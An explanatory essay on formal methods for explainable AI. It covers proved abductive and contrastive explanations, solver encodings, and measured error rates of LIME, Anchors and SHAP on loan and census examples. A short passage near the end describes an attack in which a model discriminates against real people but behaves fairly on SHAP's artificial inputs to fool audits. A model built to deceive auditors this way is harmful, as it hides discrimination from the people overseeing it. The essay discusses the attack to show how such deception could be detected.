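An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead nearly everyone who reads it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, demonstrate this with an example that needs only two features. A model has to predict a quantity Y. The first feature, X₁, equals Y minus some noise, and the second, X₂, is the noise itself, which has nothing to do with Y:

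X₁ = Y − X₂

The best possible model adds the two features together, each with a weight of 1. The noise cancels and the sum is exactly Y.

Suppose a bathroom scale is off by a random amount and a sensor measures the error. A man weighs 70 kg. The scale reads 67 and the sensor reads 3, so the model adds them and gets 70. The next day the scale reads 72 and the sensor reads −2, and the model gets 70 again. You can't tell anyone's weight from the sensor reading alone, but the model would be much worse without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

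LIME, SHAP and many other methods give the sensor reading a non-zero importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming et al., 2023) derives this mathematically for commonly used methods, using a similar example with two correlated features. Faithfulness tests do not detect the problem. Removing the sensor reading makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that gives it importance looks faithful.

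Haufe and colleagues argue that this defeats the usual purposes of explanations. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this. A doctor who sees that age was important to the model may wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk. Similarly, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a reader cannot tell from the importance score whether the model is discriminating or removing the influence of sex from some other feature.

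The attribution is correct as a claim about the model's input-output behaviour. If someone changes the sensor reading in the computer and leaves the scale reading alone, the output changes by exactly the amount that the weight of 1 implies. But in the real world the two readings move together. If the error grows by one kilogram, the scale reads one kilogram less, and the output stays the same. So "the model's output depends on the sensor reading" is true when only that input changes and false when the error itself changes. The example is better evidence that people misread attributions than that attributions are wrong about models. It is still serious evidence, because doctors and regulators usually care about what happens when something changes in the real world.

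Using a readable model would not prevent this mistake, because people can make it even when the model is just the sum of two numbers. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about.

### Proof needs an exact claim

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, define it formally, and only then design a method to provide it. The field has mostly worked in the opposite order. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56% of the papers, the researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, but only 11% of the papers formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The model agreed with human answers in 88% of a sample of 25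 checks, so these percentages are approximate, but the gap between them is too large for the model's errors to explain.

An explanation needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove it correct. Nobody can prove that Ana's guarantor was "important" until somebody defines "important". The claim "the model approves every applicant who has a guarantor" is already exact, and proving it for this lender takes four checks, one for each combination of income and record. Choosing that claim is still a matter of judgement. As Haufe and colleagues admit, there is no ready way to prove that a formal definition captures what people wanted to know.

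The exact claim is also stronger than a perfect sufficiency score. Sufficiency tested the guarantor in only one situation, with Ana's other advantages absent. If the lender also refused anyone with large debts, an applicant with a guarantor and no debts would pass that one test, and the explanation "guarantor" would score perfectly even though the lender would refuse some applicants who have one. An abductive explanation has to hold for every combination of the other features, and a form with a hundred yes-or-no questions has far too many combinations to check one by one.

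## How an explanation is proved correct

A hundred yes-or-no questions allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different applications. To prove an abductive explanation correct, a program has to show that every application with the named answers gets the same decision, without listing them all. Researchers who explain a single machine-learning model do this by translating the model into logic and searching for a counterexample. Those who explain a whole machine, such as the robot vacuum cleaner, start from its engineers' design specification.

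### The two definitions in logic

Let v be an applicant's actual answers, κ (kappa) the model and c its decision, so that κ(v) = c. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S) → κ(x) = c

In words, every possible application x that matches the real one on the features in S gets the same decision. S is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller part of it is sufficient. The name comes from abduction, which in logic means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it.

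A set T of features is enough to change the decision if

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside T) and κ(x) ≠ c

A set of features T is a contrastive explanation if changing only the features in T can change the decision on the application, and no smaller part of T is enough to do so.

The first formula begins with "for all" and the second with "there exists", so the two kinds of explanation guarantee different things. "Bad record and no guarantor" holds for everyone in that position, whereas a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change would alter the decision. If the lender asked for an income figure instead of a yes or no, "income" could be a contrastive explanation even if no income below 80,000 would help.

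The basic definition of an abductive explanation is also awkward for numerical features, because it fixes each feature at its exact value. An explanation that holds only for people who earn exactly 54,200 is of little use to anyone else. Marques-Silva notes that researchers have since extended the definition to relations other than equality, which allows conditions such as "an income of at least 50,000".

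### Searching for a counterexample

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and determines whether anything satisfies all of them at once. To use one, researchers first write the model as constraints. The lender approves an application exactly when both of these hold:

(steady income OR guarantor) AND (clean record OR guarantor)

This is the lender's rule in a different arrangement, one that solvers can process easily.

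To check whether Ben's bad record and lack of a guarantor are sufficient for a refusal, we fix those two values, leave income open, require the model to approve the application, and run the solver. The second constraint requires a clean record or a guarantor, and the applicant has neither, so the constraints contradict each other and no application with these two values can be approved.

That answer is a proof because "every applicant like this gets refused" and "no applicant like this gets approved" are the same statement. It covers both possible incomes because the contradiction doesn't depend on income. Testing a million random applications on a larger model without finding a counterexample would give good evidence but not proof, since the next application could still be a counterexample.

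For most models, the constraints alone don't settle the question this quickly, so the solver guesses a value and follows the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices were responsible and adds a constraint that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), this kind of learning is the main reason modern solvers succeed, and they routinely handle millions of variables and tens of millions of constraints. Other solvers work with numbers as well as yes-or-no values. All of these solvers are exact if they have enough time, but some models take far too long to solve.

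A counterexample is easier to check than a finding that none exists, because anyone can run the model on the counterexample and see the decision change. If the solver finds none, the user has no such test and has to rely on the solver and the constraints. For every possible input, the constraints must allow the output that the model computes and rule out every other.

### Why the lender refused Ben

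The solver can test an explanation, but an algorithm has to propose it first. The deletion algorithm, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev present in six lines, starts with all the features. The full set is always sufficient, because only one possible application has the same value as Ben's for every feature. The algorithm then tries dropping each feature in turn.

| Feature to drop | Values still fixed | Can the model approve? | Result |
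|---|---|---|---|
| Income | bad record, no guarantor | No | Drop income |
| Record | no guarantor | Yes, with a steady income and a clean record | Keep record |
| Guarantor | bad record | Yes, with a guarantor | Keep guarantor |

The proved reason for the refusal is "bad record and no guarantor".

One pass through the features is enough. The record had to stay fixed because an applicant without a guarantor could still get approved, and that applicant would remain possible if fewer values were fixed later. A form with a hundred questions therefore needs at most a hundred solver runs, though each may be slow.

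The algorithm is older than explainable AI. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to work from the early 1990s on finding out why a set of constraints has no solution, and mention that some authors see it already in John Stuart Mill. Ben's case is such a problem. The lender's rule and the demand for approval are fixed constraints, while "steady income", "bad record" and "no guarantor" are removable. Together they contradict each other, because the model refused him. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of removable constraints that still contradicts the fixed ones, where "smallest" means that it contains nothing superfluous. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal ends the contradiction. Researchers could therefore reuse decades of existing algorithms, which is much of why the field got started so quickly.

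### Why the lender approved Ana

For Ana, the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If it starts with income, it can drop income and then record, because the guarantor alone ensures approval, leaving {guarantor}. If it starts with the guarantor, it can drop that but must keep the other two, leaving {income, record}. Both explanations are correct and minimal, although one is twice as long. Finding the shortest explanation is computationally harder than finding a minimal one.

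Ana also has two contrastive explanations. No single loss would make the model refuse her, but it would refuse her if she lost both her steady income and her guarantor, or both her clean record and her guarantor.

| | Ana's approval | Ben's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {income, record}, {guarantor} | {record, guarantor} |
| Contrastive | {income, guarantor}, {record, guarantor} | {record}, {guarantor} |

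Each row of this table determines the other. Overturning Ana's approval requires changing at least one feature in every sufficient reason for it, which means the guarantor and either income or record. The smallest such sets are her two contrastive explanations, {income, guarantor} and {record, guarantor}. Conversely, a set of features guarantees her approval if it contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, because holding those features fixed blocks every way of overturning it. The guarantor alone does this, and so do income and record together.

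A hitting set of several sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. In general, the abductive explanations of a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. This theorem goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. Programs use it to list all the explanations of a decision, since each explanation of one kind narrows the search for explanations of the other.

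A complete list of abductive explanations can settle questions that a single one cannot. Suppose an applicant suspects that the lender refused her because of her sex. An explanation that does not include sex gives her little reassurance, because another one might. If sex appears in none of them, it is irrelevant to her refusal in the precise sense that no minimal reason for the refusal includes it. Sex could still matter to the decision about another applicant. Income, for example, appears in no explanation of Ben's refusal but does appear in one explanation of Ana's approval.

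### Advice that Ben can rely on

Ben's contrastive explanations suggest that he should clear his record or find a guarantor. If he clears his record but loses his job before he reapplies, the lender will refuse him again. The explanation was still correct, because it only covered applicants whose other features stayed the same.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes a kind of explanation that states which features have to stay the same when others change. Its running example uses the lender's rule and Ben's exact values. The method takes an altered applicant whom the model would approve and computes an abductive explanation of that approval. With a clean record, Ben would get his loan because of his income and record, so he should clear his record and keep his steady income. With a guarantor, he would get it because of the guarantor alone,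 so nothing else would have to stay the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on neural networks and on ensembles of decision trees, which combine the outputs of many trees, and found it efficient enough to use. Popular methods that show the applicant one altered example usually needed at least as many changes, and they guaranteed nothing beyond that example. The wider guarantee seems a real advantage for applicants, whose circumstances usually change while they fix one problem, but it assumes that the lender does not replace its model in the meantime.

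### A neural network as constraints

The lender's rule was already written in logic, but a neural network consists of arithmetic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show the translation into logic on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and a single neuron. The neuron adds the inputs and subtracts 0.5. It then replaces a negative result with zero, a very common operation in neural networks called ReLU. The network outputs 1 if the neuron's final value is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Two zeros give −0.5, which becomes 0, so the output is 0. Any other input gives 0.5 or 1.5, so the output is 1. The network therefore computes "x₁ or x₂".

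Addition is easy to write as a constraint. The difficulty is the replacement of negative numbers, which the encoding handles with three extra variables:

x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s, where t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then t ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

output = 1 exactly when t > 0

The variable t holds the sum if it is positive, and s holds its size if it is negative. The switch z is 0 or 1 and forces either t or s to be zero. Without it, the solver could satisfy the first line with t = 10 and s = 10.5 and produce an output the network would never give.

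The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives an output of 1. To test whether the algorithm can drop x₁, we fix x₂ = 0 and require an output of 0. The solver finds a solution with x₁ = 0, t = 0, s = 0.5 and z = 1. This is a true counterexample, so the algorithm must keep x₁.

To see whether x₂ can go, we fix x₁ = 1 and again demand an output of 0, which means that t must be 0. The first line then becomes

s = −0.5 − x₂

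The right-hand side is negative whatever x₂ is, but s cannot be negative, so there is no counterexample, and the explanation is "x₁ = 1". The argument doesn't require trying the two values of x₂ separately, and it would also work if x₂ could be any number from 0 to 1, where trying every value would be impossible.

The method is hard to apply to large networks. A network with thousands of neurons needs a switch for each one, and in the worst case the solver has to consider an enormous number of combinations of switch settings.

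### Explanations from a specification

None of this would help the owner whose vacuum cleaner skipped a room because of a cable, since the cable is not an input to any one model. The alternative is to start with the design of the whole machine. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, do this for systems that engineers have specified as timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of the states a system can be in, with arrows for the actions that move it between states. Conditions on the arrows determine when the system may take each action, and clocks measure elapsed time.

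The vacuum cleaner might have an arrow from "cleaning" to "driving to the station" with the condition "battery low", and a second arrow between the same states with the condition "an hour has passed". To explain why the robot drives to its station, the method searches backwards from that action and collects the conditions that could lead to it. The result is a tree with the action at the top and its possible reasons below, joined by "and" if several must hold at once. When the robot later stops cleaning and drives to the station, its records show which conditions held. Schwammberger and Klös apply the method to a controller that takes a self-driving car across a junction.

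They then tailor a separate tree to each audience, such as engineers or owners. Schwammberger explains that the tree's size is a compromise, because too much information makes explanations slow to compute and too little leaves some events unexplained. Finally, the tree changes while the machine is in use, for example when the robot meets a kind of obstacle its designers had not foreseen.

Both later steps, tailoring the explanation to its audience and adding to it when the robot meets something new, can weaken the proof. A robot might brake only when there is an obstacle in the way and dirt on a sensor. If the owner's version mentions only the obstacle, the stated reason is no longer sufficient. The deletion algorithm removes a condition only after the solver has shown that the decision does not depend on it, whereas tailoring removes what the audience is unlikely to need. Schwammberger's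 definition requires a good explanation to stem from a correct one, but this does not ensure that the shortened version is correct. A branch that the robot adds after meeting a new obstacle does not follow from the original specification, so somebody would have to verify it again.

### Deciding when to explain

A lender has to explain a decision when the applicant asks, but a machine that acts all day also needs a way to tell which of its actions call for an explanation. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues proposed a loop for this in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). They called it MAB-EX, for Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain, and adapted it from IBM's loop for software that adjusts itself.

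In the first phase, the system records sensor data, its controllers' commands and its exchanges with the user. In the second, it looks for signs that someone needs an explanation. The clearest sign is a question, such as "Why are we leaving the highway?" Others are unusual sensor readings, a sudden change in the user's behavior, or a series of commands that contradict each other. In the third phase, the system uses a model such as the explanation tree to find the reasons, and in the fourth it puts them into a form that suits the recipient. If the model does not cover what happened, a learning component updates it, perhaps with the help of a human expert, and the system gives the explanation later.

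A system can also give an explanation before anyone notices anything odd. Leue and colleagues imagine a passenger whose self-driving car is about to leave her usual route to work because of roadworks. The system tells her in advance, so she doesn't have to work out what is going on.

Blumreiter and colleagues illustrate the loop with a driver who has to stop at roadworks although they are on the opposite side and the road ahead looks free. An oncoming car that the driver cannot see yet is already in the narrow stretch, and an ambulance behind it has registered for priority. Either reason alone would be enough to stop the driver, so the case has the same structure as Ana's approval. Each reason is an abductive explanation, and the driver could go only if both were removed. A driver who heard only about the oncoming car would be puzzled if the signal still showed "stop" after that car had passed.

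They sketch two ways of finding these reasons. In the first, people who know the system write a tree of causes by hand, which is simple but covers only the causes they thought of. In the second, the specification consists of short executable rules, each with a comment in plain English that the system shows when the rule applies. For example, one rule forbids a car to enter while others are coming the other way, and its comment gives the oncoming cars as the reason. Engineers can even use the rules as the software that runs the system, so that the explanation and the behaviour come from the same text. But a programmer still writes each comment by hand, and a proof about the rule would not reveal that the comment was wrong.

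### How much of this exists

Schwammberger and Klös gave no implementation of their extraction method in 2022, and the method was still conceptual two years later. Work on MAB-EX since then has mostly refined its requirements. In a 2025 bachelor's thesis supervised by Schwammberger's group, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, Leue found the framework "still defined fairly coarse". Leue collected 77 requirements for self-explaining systems from the literature and derived 21 more from the needs of people using a traffic management system. The requirements explicitly built into MAB-EX did not cover all of those needs. In their 2026 paper, Leue and colleagues reduced the requirements to nine and checked them against two imagined traffic scenarios.

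The rest of the field is not much further along. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found only 24 that dealt with systems able to explain their own behaviour while running. Many of those were mainly conceptual, with a proof of concept at most. The review describes MAB-EX as largely conceptual and only partly implemented as a prototype. Some of the systems that do run offer no proof that their explanations are correct. One, on a model car, gives heuristic explanations, using a neural network to detect odd behaviour and match it to a list of causes learned in training.

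The best evidence that software can derive causes from timed automata is a prototype that a different group, Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024), present in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*. It explains why a system broke a requirement written in MITL, a logical language for requirements with time limits. Their main example amounts to two robots that share a doorway and must never be in it together. Each robot stays in the doorway for exactly three minutes. One enters after one minute and the other after two, so the requirement fails.

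The prototype identifies four causes, which are each robot's short wait and each robot's entry. To test a wait, it changes that wait and keeps everything else the same. If the second robot had waited until the first had left, there would have been no violation, so its short wait was a cause. A wait can have any length, so there are infinitely many altered histories. Finkbeiner and colleagues construct a new automaton whose possible runs are exactly those histories, and search it with a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a system model. A model checker can therefore do for a specification what the solver does for a neural network. The prototype computed causes in a reasonable time on several benchmarks from the literature.

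This shows that the central step, from a formal specification to a proved cause, can be automated. But the prototype's causes are meant for engineers looking for a fault. It has no component that decides when to give an explanation or turns a cause into a sentence for the owner of a vacuum cleaner.

### What each proof is about

A proof about a machine-learning model treats the model as a function from inputs to outputs. It can establish that every possible applicant with a guarantor gets a loan, but it does not show which of Ana's two reasons the program used.

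A proof from a specification can take the order of events into account. Finkbeiner and colleagues recall a standard example from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the simple test of changing one thing does not identify her throw as a cause. Halpern and Pearl solve this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so that the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. If the lender's program reads income and record first and stops there, Ana's guarantor is like Billy's throw. A specification of the program's steps could identify income and record as the actual cause.

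The drawback is that a specification describes what engineers meant to build, whereas the constraints for a neural network describe the trained network itself, weight by weight. Leue and colleagues reply that the systems they have in mind correspond to their models "from the ground up", which is a fair answer where software comes directly from the specification. It doesn't cover the cable on the threshold, which is there whether or not anyone included cables in the model of the room.

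Schwammberger's phrase "provably correct system models" could also mean either that the models describe the machine accurately or that they satisfy the machine's requirements. The second reading would exclude the explanations that Finkbeiner and colleagues compute, because their models provably break a requirement. The first reading is more useful, since people want explanations most when something has gone wrong, but a model's accuracy is harder to prove.

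Some proofs cover only a sample of decisions, rather than a whole model or a specification. Marques-Silva notes that if a bank will not reveal its model, researchers can compute abductive explanations from a sample of its past decisions. The logic is just as strict, but the guarantee covers only the applications in the sample, so an explanation could fail for the next applicant.

The two approaches could in principle work together. Beyer and colleagues point out that methods for explaining AI models can form part of a self-explaining system. A specification could establish that a car braked because its camera software reported a pedestrian, and a solver could then prove which parts of the image were sufficient for that report. The second proof would require a network small enough for the solver to handle, but software that recognises pedestrians usually uses much larger ones.

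## How often explanations without proof are wrong

A solver that can prove an explanation correct can also check explanations produced by other methods. For models small enough for a solver to handle, researchers have used this to measure how often heuristic explanations are wrong.

### Three heuristic methods

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Each feature's score is its weight in that sum.

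Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "no hair, milk, teeth or fins", under which the model's output stays the same. It tests candidate rules on randomly altered inputs and, by default, accepts a rule if it estimates that the output stays the same at least 95% of the time.

SHAP computes Shapley values, as we did for Ana, but when a feature is missing, it averages the model's output over the values the feature could have instead of treating the feature as absent. It usually estimates that average from a sample.

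All three can work just by running the model and looking at its outputs, so people can use them on models of any size. But the methods give no guarantee about untested inputs.

### Looking for counterexamples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked LIME and Anchors on five public datasets about people. Two concern credit, two concern reoffending, and one is census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees. They then explained the model's output for every distinct person in the data, between 778 and 5,579 per dataset. For each explanation, a solver searched for any possible input that matched it but got a different output.

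They called an explanation optimistic if the solver found such a counterexample, since the named features then didn't guarantee the output. An explanation was pessimistic if it had no counterexample but included a feature that the solver could drop. They called the rest realistic. These were correct and had no unnecessary features, which makes them abductive explanations. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it names, so the researchers used the number in a proved explanation for the same person.

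| Dataset | Optimistic, LIME | Optimistic, Anchors | Average features named by Anchors | Average after the solver's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| North Carolina prisons (reoffending) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

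On the Lending Club loans, 97.0% of Anchors' explanations were realistic, but on German credit only 0.1% were. The last two columns suggest that this is because explanations for German credit need more features. One or two features determine most Lending Club decisions, so a heuristic finds them easily. On German credit, the solver's explanations included nine features on average, and even the shortest ones that guarantee the output averaged more than six, but Anchors' included only about two. Pessimistic explanations made up at most 1.7% of Anchors' explanations but up to 20.6% of LIME's.

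The German credit result is the 99.7% that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cited in arguing for formal methods. It is less damning than it sounds, because a single counterexample among millions of possible inputs makes an explanation optimistic. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early description of Anchors, defines a rule's precision as the share of the inputs it covers that get the same output, and asks only for high precision with high probability. A rule that holds for 95% of those inputs meets that standard, but it fails the solver's check because it has counterexamples. A lender could honestly give such a rule to an applicant if it added that about one in twenty similar cases turns out differently.

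Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who presented the full Anchors method in 2018, described its rules as local, "sufficient" conditions for predictions. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva objects that the rules usually are not sufficient, so they can mislead people by leaving out critical features. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that Anchors' explanations of decision trees also fell short of the method's own default precision target of 95%, whether the inputs followed the data distribution or were all equally likely.

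### Unmarried husbands

A more serious objection to the 2019 figures is that many of the counterexamples may be people who could not exist. The solver tries every combination of values, and the census data record both marital status and family role, so it could refute an explanation using an unmarried husband as a counterexample. By contrast, the toad that refuted the explanation of the pit viper was a real animal in the dataset.

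*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a later study involving all three researchers, addressed this objection. A program searched each dataset for rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if someone is a husband, he is married". It found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset on average, each linking at most five features. The solver's counterexamples then had to obey these rules. The study used 62 versions of 24 public datasets and three kinds of model: decision lists (chains of if-then rules), boosted trees, and binarised neural networks (a simplified kind that is easier to translate into logic). The table gives the share of explanations that were correct, first without the rules and then with them.

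| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |

Most of the errors the solver had found in Anchors' explanations therefore depended on people whom the rules exclude. SHAP did best, partly because of how the researchers scored it. They counted every feature whose score pointed towards the output as part of the explanation. A longer list of features is more likely to guarantee the output, and a list of all the features always does. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary. The researchers scored LIME the same way as SHAP and it still did worst, so length cannot be the whole reason for SHAP's result.

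The second figure in each cell may also be too high, because the rules are not perfect. On data that the program had not seen, each rule held for about 99% of people on average. With nearly 2,000 rules, a new person would therefore break more than a dozen on average. A few unusual people may account for most of these violations, and the solver would treat them as impossible although they exist. The first figure, however, is a minimum, because an explanation that holds for every conceivable person also holds for every real one.

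The evidence supports a weaker version of the premise that unproved explanations are wrong too often. The claim that nearly all the explanations are wrong does not hold when impossible people are excluded. But more than a quarter of Anchors' explanations were still wrong, as were between 39% and 69% of LIME's. SHAP's error rate was only 5% to 8%, and whether that is too high depends on the stakes.

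Proved explanations can also rely on people who could not exist. In one example from the study, a model predicts that a separated man whose family role is "not in family" earns less than $50,000. A solver can prove that changing his marital status to "married" would change the prediction. But according to the rules, no married man has the role "not in family", so the contrastive explanation has to change both his status and his role. For some people in the experiments, applying the rules increased the smallest contrastive explanation from one feature to as many as 15. Ignoring these rules therefore makes heuristic explanations look worse than they are and proved contrastive explanations look more useful than they are. Proved abductive explanations stay correct without the rules, but they can be longer than necessary.

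The researchers also wrote an algorithm that lists the rules each explanation relies on, so that someone who knows the subject can reject a dubious one.

### A score of zero for the deciding feature

The 2022 study used only the signs of SHAP's scores, but people usually look at their sizes too. Létoffé and colleagues use small models to show that the sizes can mislead. One of these models has only two features, so we can work through it as a story about loans.

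Suppose the lender has a second model that predicts its profit on a loan, in thousands of euros. The predicted profit is always 1 if the borrower has a guarantor. Without a guarantor, the lender charges more, so the predicted profit is 3/2 if the borrower has a steady income, but the model predicts a loss of 1/2 if the borrower doesn't.

| Guarantor (x₁) | Steady income (x₂) | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|
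| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

Ana has both, so the model predicts 1. Her guarantor settles this, and her income cannot change it. To calculate the SHAP scores, we need the average prediction for each set of known features, with all four kinds of borrower equally likely:

nothing known: (1 + 1 + 3/2 − 1/2) / 4 = 3/4

guarantor known: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

income known: (1 + 3/2) / 2 = 5/4

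both known: 1

There are two orders in which to reveal Ana's features. If the guarantor comes first, the average rises from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4, and the income then adds nothing. If the income comes first, the average rises from 3/4 to 5/4, a contribution of 1/2, and the guarantor then brings it back down to 1, a contribution of −1/4. Each feature's score is the average of its two contributions:

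guarantor: (1/4 − 1/4) / 2 = 0

income: (0 + 1/2) / 2 = 1/4

The feature that decided the prediction gets a score of zero, and the feature that could not have changed it gets all the credit.

This happens because the averages include borrowers without a guarantor, whose predictions are irrelevant to Ana's. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a general recipe. If the model predicts 1 + 2α for borrowers with only an income and 1 − 6α for those with neither, the guarantor's score is always 0 and the income's score is α. The table above uses α = 1/4. With α = 100, Ana's income would score 100, although the predictions for everyone with a guarantor would not change.

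Létoffé and colleagues answer part of the objection that this example could be contrived by giving a similar one in which the features can take any value in a range and the output never jumps. More usefully, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for a milder fault in models that they had not designed to show it. They counted the inputs for which an irrelevant feature, one that appears in no abductive explanation, had a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring sign. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) in a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 16.8% in a textbook tree that judges whether a fruit is ripe. They also built five decision diagrams, another kind of readable classifier, from public datasets and found the fault in 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases they tested. The percentages for the two trees count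 every combination of values, so they may include combinations that no real patient or fruit could have.

### Average contributions and deciding features

The natural defence of SHAP is that it measures a feature's average contribution, not whether the feature is enough to guarantee the output. In the profit model, learning that Ana has a guarantor raises the expected profit if we know nothing else, but lowers it if we already know her income. Both effects are real, and they cancel out when SHAP averages them.

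Ben's refusal makes the defence more attractive. If all combinations of his three features are equally likely, his steady income gets an exact SHAP score of +1/12 towards approval, although changing his income alone could not have got him the loan. We can reasonably take the score to mean that his income counted in his favour but not enough. The abductive explanation, "bad record and no guarantor", leaves this out.

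Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they would be mystified if these scores had any meaning that did not mislead people. They also quote earlier researchers who justified using Shapley values by promising that a feature with "no influence" on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. Ana's income has no influence, in the ordinary sense, on her predicted profit, yet it scores 1/4. They think one counterexample is enough to show that a theory is unsound.

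The defence is mathematically correct, but it does not justify the way people use the scores. Anyone who sees a zero next to "guarantor" will probably conclude that the guarantor made no difference, but without one the predicted profit would have been 3/2 instead of 1. A single counterexample refutes the claim that scores track influence, though not the more modest claim that they describe averages, which Ana is unlikely to have asked about.

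Critics outside the formal-methods group have found other problems. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that SHAP requires a choice of how to fill in missing features, and that both usual methods are flawed. The first averages over people who share the known values, which can give a score to a feature the model ignores just because it is correlated with one the model uses. The second fills in the missing value independently of the known ones. If a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, this method creates inputs where the product is wrong, which the model has never learned to handle. SHAP can therefore depend on impossible inputs, just as the solver's counterexamples do.

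Under the first approach, adding an exact copy of a feature can change the other features' scores even though the model's predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues advise against using Shapley values to explain models except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output with a simpler quantity, which is 1 if a set of features guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. With this change, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the profit model, adding the guarantor makes the set sufficient in both orders, so the guarantor scores 1 and the income scores 0. For Ana's loan approval, the new definition gives 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for income and record, the same as in our first calculation.

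After the correction, Ben's record and his lack of a guarantor score 1/2 each and his income scores 0, so the scores no longer show that his income counted in his favour. No score can be negative, because fixing one more feature never stops a set from being sufficient. The researchers call these scores "corrected", which is fair if people want to know what guaranteed the output, but anyone who wants to know which facts counted for and against Ben needs a different explanation.

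In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. They measured the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a four-feature model that classifies irises, less than 0.1 for a dataset with 85 features and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the result for the digits but not for the irises. The two tools also use different definitions of the scores, so a difference between their rankings does not prove that either is wrong.

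In these experiments nuSHAP checked only the inputs that SHAP had sampled, because a full check would have taken too long. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". The corrected scores are defined more rigorously than SHAP's, but for large models there is still no proof that they are correct for the model itself.

### Explanations that deceive on purpose

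Someone can also build a model deliberately to produce misleading explanations. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the unrealistic inputs SHAP creates. The attacker builds a model that discriminates illegally against real people but behaves differently on inputs that look artificial. SHAP's averages rely on those inputs, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

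A lender with something to hide could do the same, and error rates measured on ordinary models would not apply to its explanations. Hiding it would be harder if a solver had access to the lender's actual model. The solver could search for two applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions, regardless of how the model behaved on artificial inputs.

### From small tables to large networks

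Checking an explanation against every possible input takes a solver, so the researchers could measure these error rates only on small models. The largest networks in the 2022 study had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 neurons. Solvers can't handle large networks, so nobody can prove their explanations correct or count the wrong ones this way.

Small models are a reasonable guide for loan decisions, where the data are usually tables and boosted trees are among the most widely used kinds of model. But the two credit datasets in the 2019 study gave the lowest and highest error rates for Anchors, 3.0% and 99.7%. A bank therefore cannot take its error rate from another study and would have to check its own model.

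Almost all of these measurements come from a small group of researchers who advocate formal methods. This matters less than it might because counterexamples are easy to check. Other researchers may reasonably dispute the standard that a single exception makes an explanation wrong.

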